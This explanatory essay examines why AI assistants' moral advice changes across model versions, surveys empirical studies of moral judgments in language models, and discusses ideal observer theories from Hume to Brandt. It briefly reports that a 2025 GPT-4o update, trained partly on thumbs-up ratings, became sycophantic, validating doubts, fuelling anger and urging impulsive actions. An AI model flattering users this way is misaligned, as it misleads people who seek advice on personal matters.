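# Moral advice that changes between AI model versions, and the ideal of a stable judge

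## How an AI's moral advice can change when the model is replaced

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time by estimating which fragment is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models and offer them to the public as chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude) and to other firms to use in their own products. People ask the assistants all kinds of questions, including moral ones such as whether to report a colleague, whether a lie was justified, or what they owe a difficult parent. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a public account of a failed update, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier.

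An AI assistant's reply to a moral question often contains a verdict, a judgment that an act is right, wrong, permissible or required in a given case. Developers replace or alter their assistants' models every few months, and the new model can return a different verdict on the same case. People can ask a human adviser why she changed her mind, but an assistant's user may have no way of learning that anything changed. To defer to an adviser is to adopt a verdict because the adviser gave it, not because one has seen the reasons for it. Whether an adviser that changes in this way can deserve deference depends partly on what changes and why.

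### The layers behind a verdict

Developers begin by pretraining the model. They have it predict the next fragment across a vast body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the predictions improve. The model learns moral content along with the rest of the text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after their later training. In the pretrained models, it finds a separate internal direction for each of the five foundations of moral foundations theory, a psychological account that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These directions were already present before later training, which altered them differently in different model families. A new model pretrained on different text may therefore start with a different balance between, for example, loyalty and care.

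Such differences can survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how the pretraining text discussed AI systems, then put all four variants of the model through identical later training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Models pretrained on favourable discussion of AI remained better aligned than the baselines. Alignment there means good conduct as an AI system, which is different from giving moral advice about, for example, a family quarrel. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a reason to expect something similar for values in general, because pretraining covers a far broader range of contexts than later training and so has more opportunities to shape behaviour across different situations.

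Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI describes two steps. It first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then it has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it accords with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. Changing the relative importance of these signals is enough to change the assistant.

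In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the existing signal that had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. If a user asked that week whether she had been right to stop speaking to her brother, the advice came from a model that had just been pushed towards agreement by its training.

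Experiments on small open models suggest which parts of later training matter. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with one model that had already received extra training on texts about compassion, then post-trained one version on general helpfulness data and another on programming data. Helpfulness training lowered the score on English questions from a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty by 25.5 percentage points. *Value Drifts* (2025) suggests that a model's stances on topics such as abortion form during fine-tuning, and further training on two popular sets of preference data barely changed them. The two results are compatible because *Helpfulness Hurts* also varied the fine-tuning data. They also suggest that the size of an update is a poor guide to its moral effect, since much depends on which data the developer changed and at which step.

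Changes to the remaining layers do not alter the weights. A system prompt is standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Developers can rewrite it in minutes. When OpenAI saw the effects of its April update, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about a day. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.6 its own system prompt in the Claude apps, so a user who switches models there can get new instructions as well as new weights.

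Even the placement and order of instructions can affect a model's moral judgments. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had four models assign the blame. For a sample of 1,200 texts, they then varied only the format of the task, such as by moving the instructions into the system prompt or asking for the explanation before the verdict. The structured formats agreed in 67.6 percent of comparisons. When the researchers added a format with no instructions, all three agreed in only 35.7 percent. Some of that further drop may be an artefact, because another model had to sort the free-form answers into categories, and two people doing the same sorting agreed on just 66.1 percent of a test sample. The 67.6 percent figure doesn't depend on that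 sorting.

Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers and can block either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the two products as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Developers also retune filters between versions. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 produces fewer unnecessary blocks than its predecessor, as Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Those filters concern cybersecurity and biology, so they would affect few people asking about a promise or a friendship. But if a filter does cover a moral question, the user may receive a refusal instead of a verdict, whatever the model would have answered.

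The last layer is the system that serves the model. The hardware, the software that routes requests, the rounding of weights to save memory and the method of sampling each piece of text from the model's probabilities can all affect what the user reads. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces worse answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. Changes at this level are also routine. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code in each answer that identifies the serving configuration. Even the most stable name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes. A new code is evidence that the configuration changed, but it doesn't by itself show that the model's moral advice changed. Of all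 the layers, this one has the weakest demonstrated link to moral advice.

### Releases, snapshots and silent changes

A release is a new version of a model that its developer offers in place of an older one or alongside it. A snapshot is a fixed, dated copy that a customer can request by its exact name. An alias is a general name that the developer can point at different snapshots over time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" identifies the Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot of 29 September 2025, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. Aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week after it came out, according to a 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*.

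Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left the date out of its model names, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic promises not to update the weights under such a name, but reserves the right to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and warns that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Version pinning, which means choosing a snapshot and staying with it, therefore fixes the weights but not these other components.

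Most people who ask for moral advice do so through an app and never see any of these names. Between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all under the same label. It did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. This was therefore a silent change, meaning one that users are not told about. Two users can also reach different systems on the same day. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that developers test new configurations on part of the public and serve different ones by region or account, all under the same name.

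### Noise and shift

An unchanged model may give different verdicts when asked the same question twice, because the serving software usually draws each fragment of text at random from the likelier candidates. This variation is called noise. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, distinguishes it from instability caused by updates, hidden prompts and other changes on the provider's side. A shift is any change in verdicts between two versions or dates that is larger than noise, whether good or bad. A flip is a single case on which the old and new versions give opposite verdicts.

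To tell a shift from noise, one has to measure the noise first. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva put the same dilemmas to the same models three times, the models disagreed with themselves on 4 to 13 percent of them. On 200 dilemmas the researchers drew fifteen further answers per model and computed the normalised entropy:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible verdicts, five here (the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict), and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The value is 0 when all fifteen answers agree and 1 when they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. A split of twelve to three gives 0.31. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, close to perfect repetition, and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157.

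These figures provide a baseline for judging whether an update has changed a model's moral advice. If the old version contradicts itself on a tenth of a set of dilemmas, a difference between the old and new versions on a tenth of the same set is not evidence of a shift. The baseline is higher for morally ambiguous dilemmas, where the unstable verdicts clustered, and these are presumably the dilemmas on which people most want advice.

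### The pace of replacement

New versions of an AI adviser can follow one another quickly. Anthropic released five Claude Opus models in less than eight months of 2026, at intervals of six to ten weeks. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The April and May dates are inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, where the earliest possible retirement date for an Opus model is exactly one year after its release wherever the release date is public.

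Anthropic also released models in its other lines. In *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, Constantin (2026) counted releases across the whole company. The most recent entries in Anthropic's *Announcements* include Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic also retires older models. On 30 September it gave developers two months' notice that it would retire the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot, which was then a year old. Releases may slow somewhat, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pretraining of the company's next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, according to El Nuevo Día's *Anthropic retrasa su nuevo modelo de IA por seguridad* (2026). During the delay, the company can still change everything other than pretraining.

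An ordinary user's model can be replaced without her choosing it. On 30 June, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5 the default on the Free and Pro plans (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). Someone on the Free plan who asked Claude a question in July without changing the default got an answer from a model that had not been available in March.

### The care-home case

In an invented example, a daughter promised her father, while his mind was still clear, that she would never move him to a care home. He now has dementia and is unsafe at home. He leaves the gas on, and neighbours have twice found him wandering outside at night. In March the daughter describes the situation to an AI model and asks whether she must keep her promise. Its answer is that her father's safety should come first. The developer then updates the model without changing its name or telling the family. In July her brother gives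 the model the same facts and asks whether his sister's promise still holds. This time the answer is that she must keep it.

In a real case, the siblings' different answers could have two explanations other than the update. Each sibling asked only once, so the difference could be noise. They also told the story from different positions, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dilemma from another point of view, while keeping the underlying conflict the same, changed 24.3 percent of verdicts. So suppose that someone had put the case to both versions many times in identical, neutral words, and that the March version had nearly always answered that the promise should yield and the July version nearly always that it binds. The siblings' different answers would then be a flip caused by the update.

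Thoughtful people could defend either verdict. The father had this future in mind when he asked for the promise, and he can no longer release his daughter from it. But she made it before anyone knew how dangerous his life at home would become, and he may never have meant to hold her to it in the face of such danger. The update changed none of these considerations. Which sibling got good advice? Should either of them have acted on the model's advice alone? What did the developer owe them when it changed the model: notice, an explanation, or continued access to the version the daughter had consulted?

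## What has been measured between releases

The care-home flip is a thought experiment. Researchers who compare real model versions mostly use other material, such as textbook dilemmas, ratings of short scenes and value surveys. In some of these tests, the model gives a verdict. Others measure which values or considerations it rates highly, which is further from the advice a user receives.

### The trolley comparison

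Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, put two moral dilemmas to two OpenAI models. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, would normally sacrifice the one person in both cases. Many people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man.

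*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times. The trolley prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" with an instruction to answer only yes or no and give the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5 percent of its replies and no in 30.7 percent, and gave no clear answer in the rest. o1-mini answered yes in 99.2 percent. On the footbridge problem, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini answered yes in 40.1 percent of its replies and no in 19.4 percent, and refused outright in 33.1 percent. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that a "systematic shift in ethical stances" had accompanied the improvement in the models' logical abilities.

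In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with the same GPT-4o snapshot, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two newer reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so outside researchers can no longer rerun that half of the original comparison. With the original prompt, the overall pattern was the same. GPT-4o answered yes to the trolley question in 30.3 percent of 1,000 replies, and both reasoning models answered yes much more often.

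Himmelreich then varied the wording and sent 100 requests for each combination of model and prompt. One variant reversed the order of the options to "No or Yes". Another described the scenario instead of naming it. A "neutral" variant replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with a question about whether pulling it was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed options | Case described | Permissibility |
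|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

With the original trolley prompt, support for pulling the lever rises from 14 percent in GPT-4o to 86 percent in o3, although the same GPT-4o snapshot had produced 30.3 percent nine days earlier. When the prompt describes the case, support falls slightly, from 100 to 94 percent, and the other 6 percent of o3's replies give no clear answer. The apparent shift is therefore mostly a difference in how the models respond to one particular prompt.

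Himmelreich also points out that GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered yes to the original trolley prompt every time. That result would be surprising if reasoning made models utilitarian. But it is weak evidence about the model's values, because GPT-4o-mini kept answering yes after he swapped the meanings of yes and no.

The footbridge difference partly remained when the wording changed. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini endorsed pushing the man in 71 percent of replies and o3 in 43 percent, while the two non-reasoning models never did. On the original prompt, o3-mini refused to answer 86 percent of the time and o3 55 percent, and when they did answer, both said "no" more often than "yes". Asking whether the push was permissible changed the order of the models again, with GPT-4o-mini saying yes 92 percent of the time and o3 9 percent. Himmelreich treats his wordings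 as equivalent, but pushing the man could be permissible without being what the user should do, so a model that answers these two questions differently need not be contradicting itself.

### When refusals look like a change of values

The yes rate that these studies report combines two quantities. Let r be the share of replies that contain no clear answer, and u the share of yes among the replies that do. Then

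yes rate = (1 − r) × u

Suppose an old version evades a question in 70 of 100 replies, its successor never does, and both say yes in 90 percent of their clear answers. The share of all replies that say yes rises from 27 to 90 percent, although the verdicts haven't changed. The developer may only have relaxed a safety filter, or trained the model to be less evasive about questions that mention death.

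Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low yes rate to how it answered the original trolley prompt: it refused in 21 percent of replies and discussed the problem without deciding in another 48 percent. He attributes these replies to safety training, triggered by the phrase "Should I", and argues that the training masks a utilitarian disposition that appears under the other wordings.

The explanation is probably right about the evasions, but it fits the clear answers less well, since 14 were yes and 17 were no. If GPT-4o consistently favored yes and the evasions only hid this, nearly all 31 should have been yes. The original prompt must therefore have changed some verdicts as well as suppressing others, unless a curt "No" is itself a cautious reaction to being asked for advice about a death. The wording "Should I" can't explain the results by itself either. According to Himmelreich's list of changes,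 the variant that described the case kept that question, and GPT-4o then answered yes every time. The evasions seem to have depended on the prompt both asking for advice and naming a famous problem without describing it.

People can also disagree about what counts as an evasion. Pfeffer and colleagues separate outright refusals from replies that dwell on the complexity of the choice, and they allow that the latter may reflect a proper recognition of ethical ambiguity. If a new version stops giving such replies, the change matters to users, whether or not one calls it moral, but it isn't a flip from one verdict to the opposite. If the July model in the care-home case had declined to answer, the brother would have received no advice, so his sister would have had no opposing verdict to worry about.

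### Values and reasons across generations

The trolley studies cover two dilemmas. Other researchers have covered far more moral ground, at the price of moving away from verdicts.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six companies rate 116 short scenes from 0, not at all wrong, to 4, extremely wrong. Each scene violates a single moral foundation or a mere social convention. In a loyalty scene, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a study published in 2015. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For almost every company, the larger and more capable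 models were further from the human ratings, giving less weight to loyalty and authority.

This is the clearest suggestion in the literature of a common direction, but Kirgis calls the results preliminary. He used one prompt and one human sample, and his ordering by capability mixes size with generation, so it does not isolate what happens when one version replaces another. The design also cannot show which step of training is responsible. He offers the hypothesis that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. A model's rating of how bad it is to mock one's employer does not show which side it will take when loyalty to someone conflicts with that person's safety, so it would be rash to infer that newer models care less about a daughter's promise to her father.

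Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran a much larger study, sending 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They scored the models' answers to survey questions on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. They placed the models in the same space as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. In the GPT line, they compared GPT-2 from 2019, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that each generation's answers clustered more tightly than those of the one before. They conclude that training progressively consolidates a model's values.

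In their table, however, the spread of answers grew across the three assistants, from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. The tightening seems to come mainly from the difference between GPT-2, a text predictor that OpenAI never trained as an assistant, and the later models. That difference has little to do with the updates users experience now.

The same table gives each model's distance from the average survey respondent. GPT-4o is at 0.952 and GPT-5 at 0.974, compared with a typical distance of 0.527 for a human. The two models' distances are almost identical, but they don't show the direction in which each model differs from the average. Stimulation ranks highest for both models. Universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, ranks second for GPT-4o, while hedonism ranks second for GPT-5.

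Zhang and colleagues also tested Pfeffer and colleagues' question more cleanly, by having the same models answer with and without written reasoning. Reasoning changed the average score on all ten values. The largest change was a rise of 0.056 in hedonism. This is small compared with the scores of the human groups in the study, the most extreme of which was 0.85 on stimulation. Reasoning may affect survey answers less than answers to dilemmas, but the result does not support the idea that reasoning alone transforms a model's values.

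The most direct comparison of consecutive releases is in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* (Han and Chua, 2026). In the last week of August 2025, Han and Chua gave the Defining Issues Test to Claude 4, Claude 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5, ten times each. The test has five stories, including one about a father who considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it, and another about a doctor who must decide whether to give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller. For each story, the respondent chooses an action, rates twelve considerations for importance and ranks the top four. The main score rises as the respondent gives more weight to rights, fair procedures and moral ideals, as opposed to personal interest or existing rules.

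This score moved in opposite directions in two updates released the same summer. It fell from 63.0 to 57.6 between Claude 4 and 4.1, and rose from 59.4 to 63.8 between ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5. The standard deviations across the ten runs ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so noise is unlikely to explain either change.

It is harder to say how much this matters for advice. The ten runs reused the same five stories, so the difference would probably recur on those stories but might not on others. Han and Chua don't specify whether the Claude 4 model they tested was Opus or Sonnet, although 4.1 was an Opus model. Most importantly, each chatbot chose what the father or the doctor should do, but none of the paper's six indices records that choice, so the older and newer versions may have ranked the reasons differently and still given the same advice.

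### An audit of open models, and a finding of stability

Version comparisons are easier to control with open models, whose weights anyone can download, because researchers can hold the serving software constant. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive generations from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), giving all twelve models the same 200 questions from each of five tests, with three prompt templates. The tests cover truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and inappropriate refusals. These topics are at best related to moral advice, and four of the five tests are modified versions of the standard ones.

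For each line and test, Fan and colleagues subtracted the older generation's score from the newer one's and called the difference drift, whether it was good or bad. The average change, ignoring its sign, was 8.00 percentage points. For comparison, they simulated how much scores would differ through chance alone if the generations of a line had the same underlying accuracy. The simulated differences averaged 2.22 points, and in 99.9 percent of the simulations the average was no higher than about 3.30. The observed average was therefore 3.6 times the simulated one. The researchers present this ratio as a description of size and not as a significance test, because the simulation treats the templates and questions as independent, which they aren't.

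Nearly half of the changes, 47.5 percent, were for the worse. Scores could also reverse direction from one generation to the next. Qwen's score on the bias test rose from 40.7 to 65.0 percent and then dropped to 43.0, so a comparison that skipped the middle generation would have shown almost no change. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported large differences between closely spaced snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newer audit suggests that such instability isn't limited to OpenAI or to that period, although it covers only models of up to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants.

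*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, reports mostly stable moral profiles in six models, but it did not compare any model with its successor, so its result is compatible with large shifts between releases. The study tested one model from each company on 90 scenes from the same collection that Kirgis used, and asked all five rounds of questions within five hours. The stability it found was in the repeated answers of unchanged models and, to some extent, in the profile that models from different companies share.

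The study by Oliver and colleagues is more useful as a measurement of noise. They calculated an intraclass correlation for each model, which is close to 1 when repeated ratings of the same scene agree and close to 0 when they vary as much as ratings of different scenes. Across all scenes it ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4, but for loyalty scenes alone it ranged from 0.05 to 0.57. The low loyalty values are partly arithmetical, because if a model rates every loyalty violation as mild, its ratings differ little between scenes. Still, Kirgis also found that models and people differed most on loyalty, and a future comparison of two versions on loyalty will need many repetitions to distinguish a real difference from noise.

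### How large the shifts are, and which way they go

The studies use different scales, so their results can't be meaningfully averaged into a single rate of moral change. When a comparison includes a measure of noise, the differences between versions are usually larger than the noise. This is true of the open-model audit and of both pairs of chatbots on the Defining Issues Test, but neither study reports verdicts on particular cases.

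Older data on actual choices come from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024). They had 52 models decide who should die when a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash. Most models were given 10,000 or 50,000 generated scenarios. For each attribute of the potential victims, they estimated an average effect, which is roughly how much the attribute changes a group's chance of being spared. GPT-4 barely changed between March 2023 and January 2024. GPT-3.5 initially showed a strong preference for sparing people who obeyed the law, with an effect of 0.7, but that preference had almost disappeared by the June 2023 snapshot. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from favouring passengers over pedestrians by 0.7 in version 001 to favouring pedestrians by the same amount in version 002.

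All of those models are now obsolete, and the format has a known weakness. Oh and Demberg tested similar dilemmas in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), and The Royal Society's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* reports that labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change a model's choice. Some of the changes between versions may therefore be changes in how a model handles labels. But the contrast between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash is too wide to ignore. One update can preserve a set of moral preferences while another, released under the same name with a new suffix, reverses one of them, and users can't tell from the version number which has happened.

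The evidence on direction is even more mixed. Kirgis found larger models further from human judgments, whereas bin Ahmad and Takemoto found larger open models closer to them, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Both findings can be correct, because the studies tested different models and used different questions and samples. Kirgis used ratings of everyday misconduct and an American sample, while bin Ahmad and Takemoto used forced choices about car crashes and a worldwide sample. Any claim that newer models are becoming more or less like us is therefore a claim about a particular questionnaire. Even a reliable trend towards human opinion would not show that the advice had improved. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises current evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human judgments, which may leave the quality of their moral reasoning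 untested.

The trolley results also limit what one can infer from any study with a single prompt. Such a study measures the model and the wording together, and two versions can react differently to the same wording. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, researchers asked it in several phrasings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Some changes of wording matter less. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed a sentence or altered a trivial detail in their Reddit dilemmas, only 7.5 percent of verdicts changed, which is within the models' ordinary noise. A comparison of versions needs to vary the features that do matter, such as who tells the story or how the question is put.

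Questionnaires have a different limitation. Oliver and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's endorsement of abstract moral principles doesn't correlate with its ratings of concrete scenes, even when both measures are based on moral foundations theory. In those findings, neither measure predicted which of two competing moral statements the model would prefer. If a new release scores lower on loyalty, we can't infer from that how it will answer the siblings in the care-home case.

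Averages also hide changes in individual answers. If two versions each answer 60 percent of 200 questions correctly, they could be right about the same 120 questions, or they could make their 80 mistakes on different questions and disagree on 160 of the 200. Fan and colleagues kept only the totals, so their data cannot show which happened. That difference is what matters to someone who asks about a single promise. None of these studies reports how often a new release contradicts its predecessor on the kind of dilemma that people bring to an adviser.

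## The ideal observer and the traits of a qualified moral judge

Deciding which of two versions gave the better advice requires some account of what makes anyone a good judge of moral questions, because even a complete count of flips would not settle it. Since the eighteenth century, many philosophers have approached this problem by describing an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial. They disagree about which traits this judge must have, and about whether its reactions make acts right or only help people find out which acts are right.

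### Hume and Smith

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that we feel more warmly towards people close to us than towards strangers, and that these feelings change with our situation. Yet we don't think people become more virtuous when they become closer to us. Hume argued that we correct our moral judgments by taking up "steady and general points of view" in thought, whatever our own situation.

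His later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) illustrates the idea with ordinary speech. A man who calls someone his enemy is talking about his own situation. If he calls the same person depraved, he expects his listeners to share the sentiment, so he has to judge from a point of view he shares with them. This requirement is fairly weak, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), an elitist could believe that the powerful have rights that ordinary people lack, and sincerely expect everyone who judges correctly to agree.

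Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's interpretation of Hume, which describes more precisely what a moral judge must do. The judge attends only to her sympathetic responses, corrects for distortions of perspective, and considers how a person's character tends to affect the "narrow circle" around him. Almost any normal adult can judge this way, because it doesn't require knowing all the actual effects of the person's character.

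Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) sets stricter requirements, though for critics of art. Its true judges combine good sense with delicate feeling, have long practice, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. Hume takes their joint verdict as the standard of beauty. One can check most of these qualities in a critic without first settling which poems are good. Anyone who wants to assess a moral adviser without already knowing the right answers needs criteria that can be checked in a similar way.

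Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) explains how an ordinary person could come to judge impartially, and Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* reconstructs the steps. We approve of another person's feeling when we imagine ourselves in his situation and find that we would feel the same. Other people judge us the same way, and we learn to see ourselves as they do. We then notice that they are sometimes misinformed or have a stake in the matter. Because we want to deserve praise and not merely receive it, we imagine an impartial spectator without those faults and ask how our conduct would look to him.

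Smith's distinction between receiving praise and deserving it applies to how developers train AI assistants. The thumbs-up ratings behind GPT-4o's failed update recorded only that users liked an answer, not whether it deserved their approval.

Smith was less clear about whether every society has its own impartial spectator. He remarked that manners considered very polite in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and he thought that a nation's manners generally suit its situation. Yet he also called the spectator "the representative of mankind". Ben-Moshe suggests that the spectator develops in two stages. People first correct for ignorance and self-interest within their society's standards, so a slaveholder might weigh other slaveholders' interests quite fairly. They can judge the standards themselves only when they stop restricting whose interests count.

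### Firth's definition

Scholars dispute whether Hume and Smith were really ideal observer theorists, but Roderick Firth certainly was. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), he proposed an analysis of what moral statements mean. To say that an act x has a moral property P, such as being wrong, is to say that

any ideal observer would have reaction R to x under conditions C.

The reaction could be a feeling of approval or disapproval, as the philosopher Richard Brandt understood it. The statement is about how an ideal observer would react, so no such observer has to exist.

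Firth called his analysis absolutist. Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth meant moral statements contain no terms whose meaning depends on who is speaking. Suppose the daughter in the care-home case says it is right to move her father, and her brother says it is wrong. If they were only reporting their own feelings, both statements could be true. On Firth's analysis they contradict each other, since both are about how any ideal observer would react. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues in the theory's favour that it can account for genuine moral disagreement, which is often hard to do in theories that tie moral truth to someone's state of mind.

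Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list six traits of Firth's observer:

- **Omniscience about non-moral facts.** The observer knows every fact except those about what is right or wrong. If it knew the moral facts as well, the definition would be circular. Firth doesn't limit its knowledge to the relevant facts either, because selecting them would already require a view about what matters morally.
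- **Omnipercipience.** The observer can visualise, imagine and use all this information at once. In the care-home case, it would vividly imagine the father's confusion at night and his daughter's exhaustion while keeping in mind what he feared when he asked for the promise.
- **Disinterestedness.** The observer has no particular interests of its own, and so no stake in the outcome.
- **Dispassionateness.** Emotions do not distort its judgment.
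- **Consistency.** Giubilini and Savulescu take this to imply, in practice, that the same moral criteria, relevant facts and type of question produce the same answer.
- **Normality in all other respects.** The observer is otherwise like an average human being.

A disinterested observer can still take promises and family ties into account. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father repeatedly promises an heirloom to one of his two sons, then tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The toss is impartial between the sons, but it ignores the obligation his promises created. Kawall also credits Cynthia Stark with showing that an impartial observer could approve of someone favouring her loved ones. The observer in the care-home case can therefore give weight to the promise without being biased towards the father.

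Dispassionateness is harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Firth's observer as unable to feel any emotion, but then it is unclear how the observer could have a feeling of approval. A weaker reading would avoid this problem by having the observer lack only emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy or personal hatred. Firth considered adding love and compassion to the observer's traits but wrote, in a passage that Campbell quotes, that these may make someone a better person without making him a better judge. Their value to a judge lies in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and the observer already has both.

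Campbell also includes consistency in his summary of Firth's traits. The summary leaves open whether a being could have the other traits without being consistent, and whether constancy over time follows from those traits.

The theory depends on the observer being normal. Knowledge and the absence of bias don't by themselves lead a being to approve of anything, so the observer's reactions have to come from its human nature. This fits awkwardly with Firth's remark, which Ben-Moshe quotes, that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God".

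The choice of traits also affects the verdicts. Campbell replaces almost all of Firth's traits with four of his own: his observer knows the relevant facts, is rational, is benevolent, and otherwise has the simplest psychology that these traits allow. Benevolence means caring impartially, and for its own sake, about the welfare of conscious creatures. This produces a form of utilitarianism in which welfare is the only essential moral value, so a promise to a father would matter only through its connection with someone's welfare. Firth's definition doesn't require that conclusion. Anyone who measures an adviser against an ideal observer therefore has to specify which observer and defend its traits.

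### A definition or a standard

Firth used the ideal observer to explain what moral words mean, whereas Brandt used it mainly as a standard for deciding which moral judgments are correct. Several objections to Firth's definition therefore barely weaken Brandt's standard. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), Brandt calls his procedure the qualified attitude method. In outline, we discount an attitude unless it is informed and impartial, comes from a normal state of mind, and fits a consistent set of general principles.

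Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, reports the objection that we can coherently suppose an ideal observer is mistaken. If "wrong" simply meant "an ideal observer would disapprove of it", that supposition would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Some philosophers who identify the observer with God reply that we can also seem to imagine water that isn't H₂O, although water is H₂O. This reply defends a claim about what rightness is, but gives up the claim that competent speakers already use "right" to mean what an ideal observer would approve of. The ideal observer can serve as a standard without either claim, since it can be a good guide even if we can imagine it going wrong.

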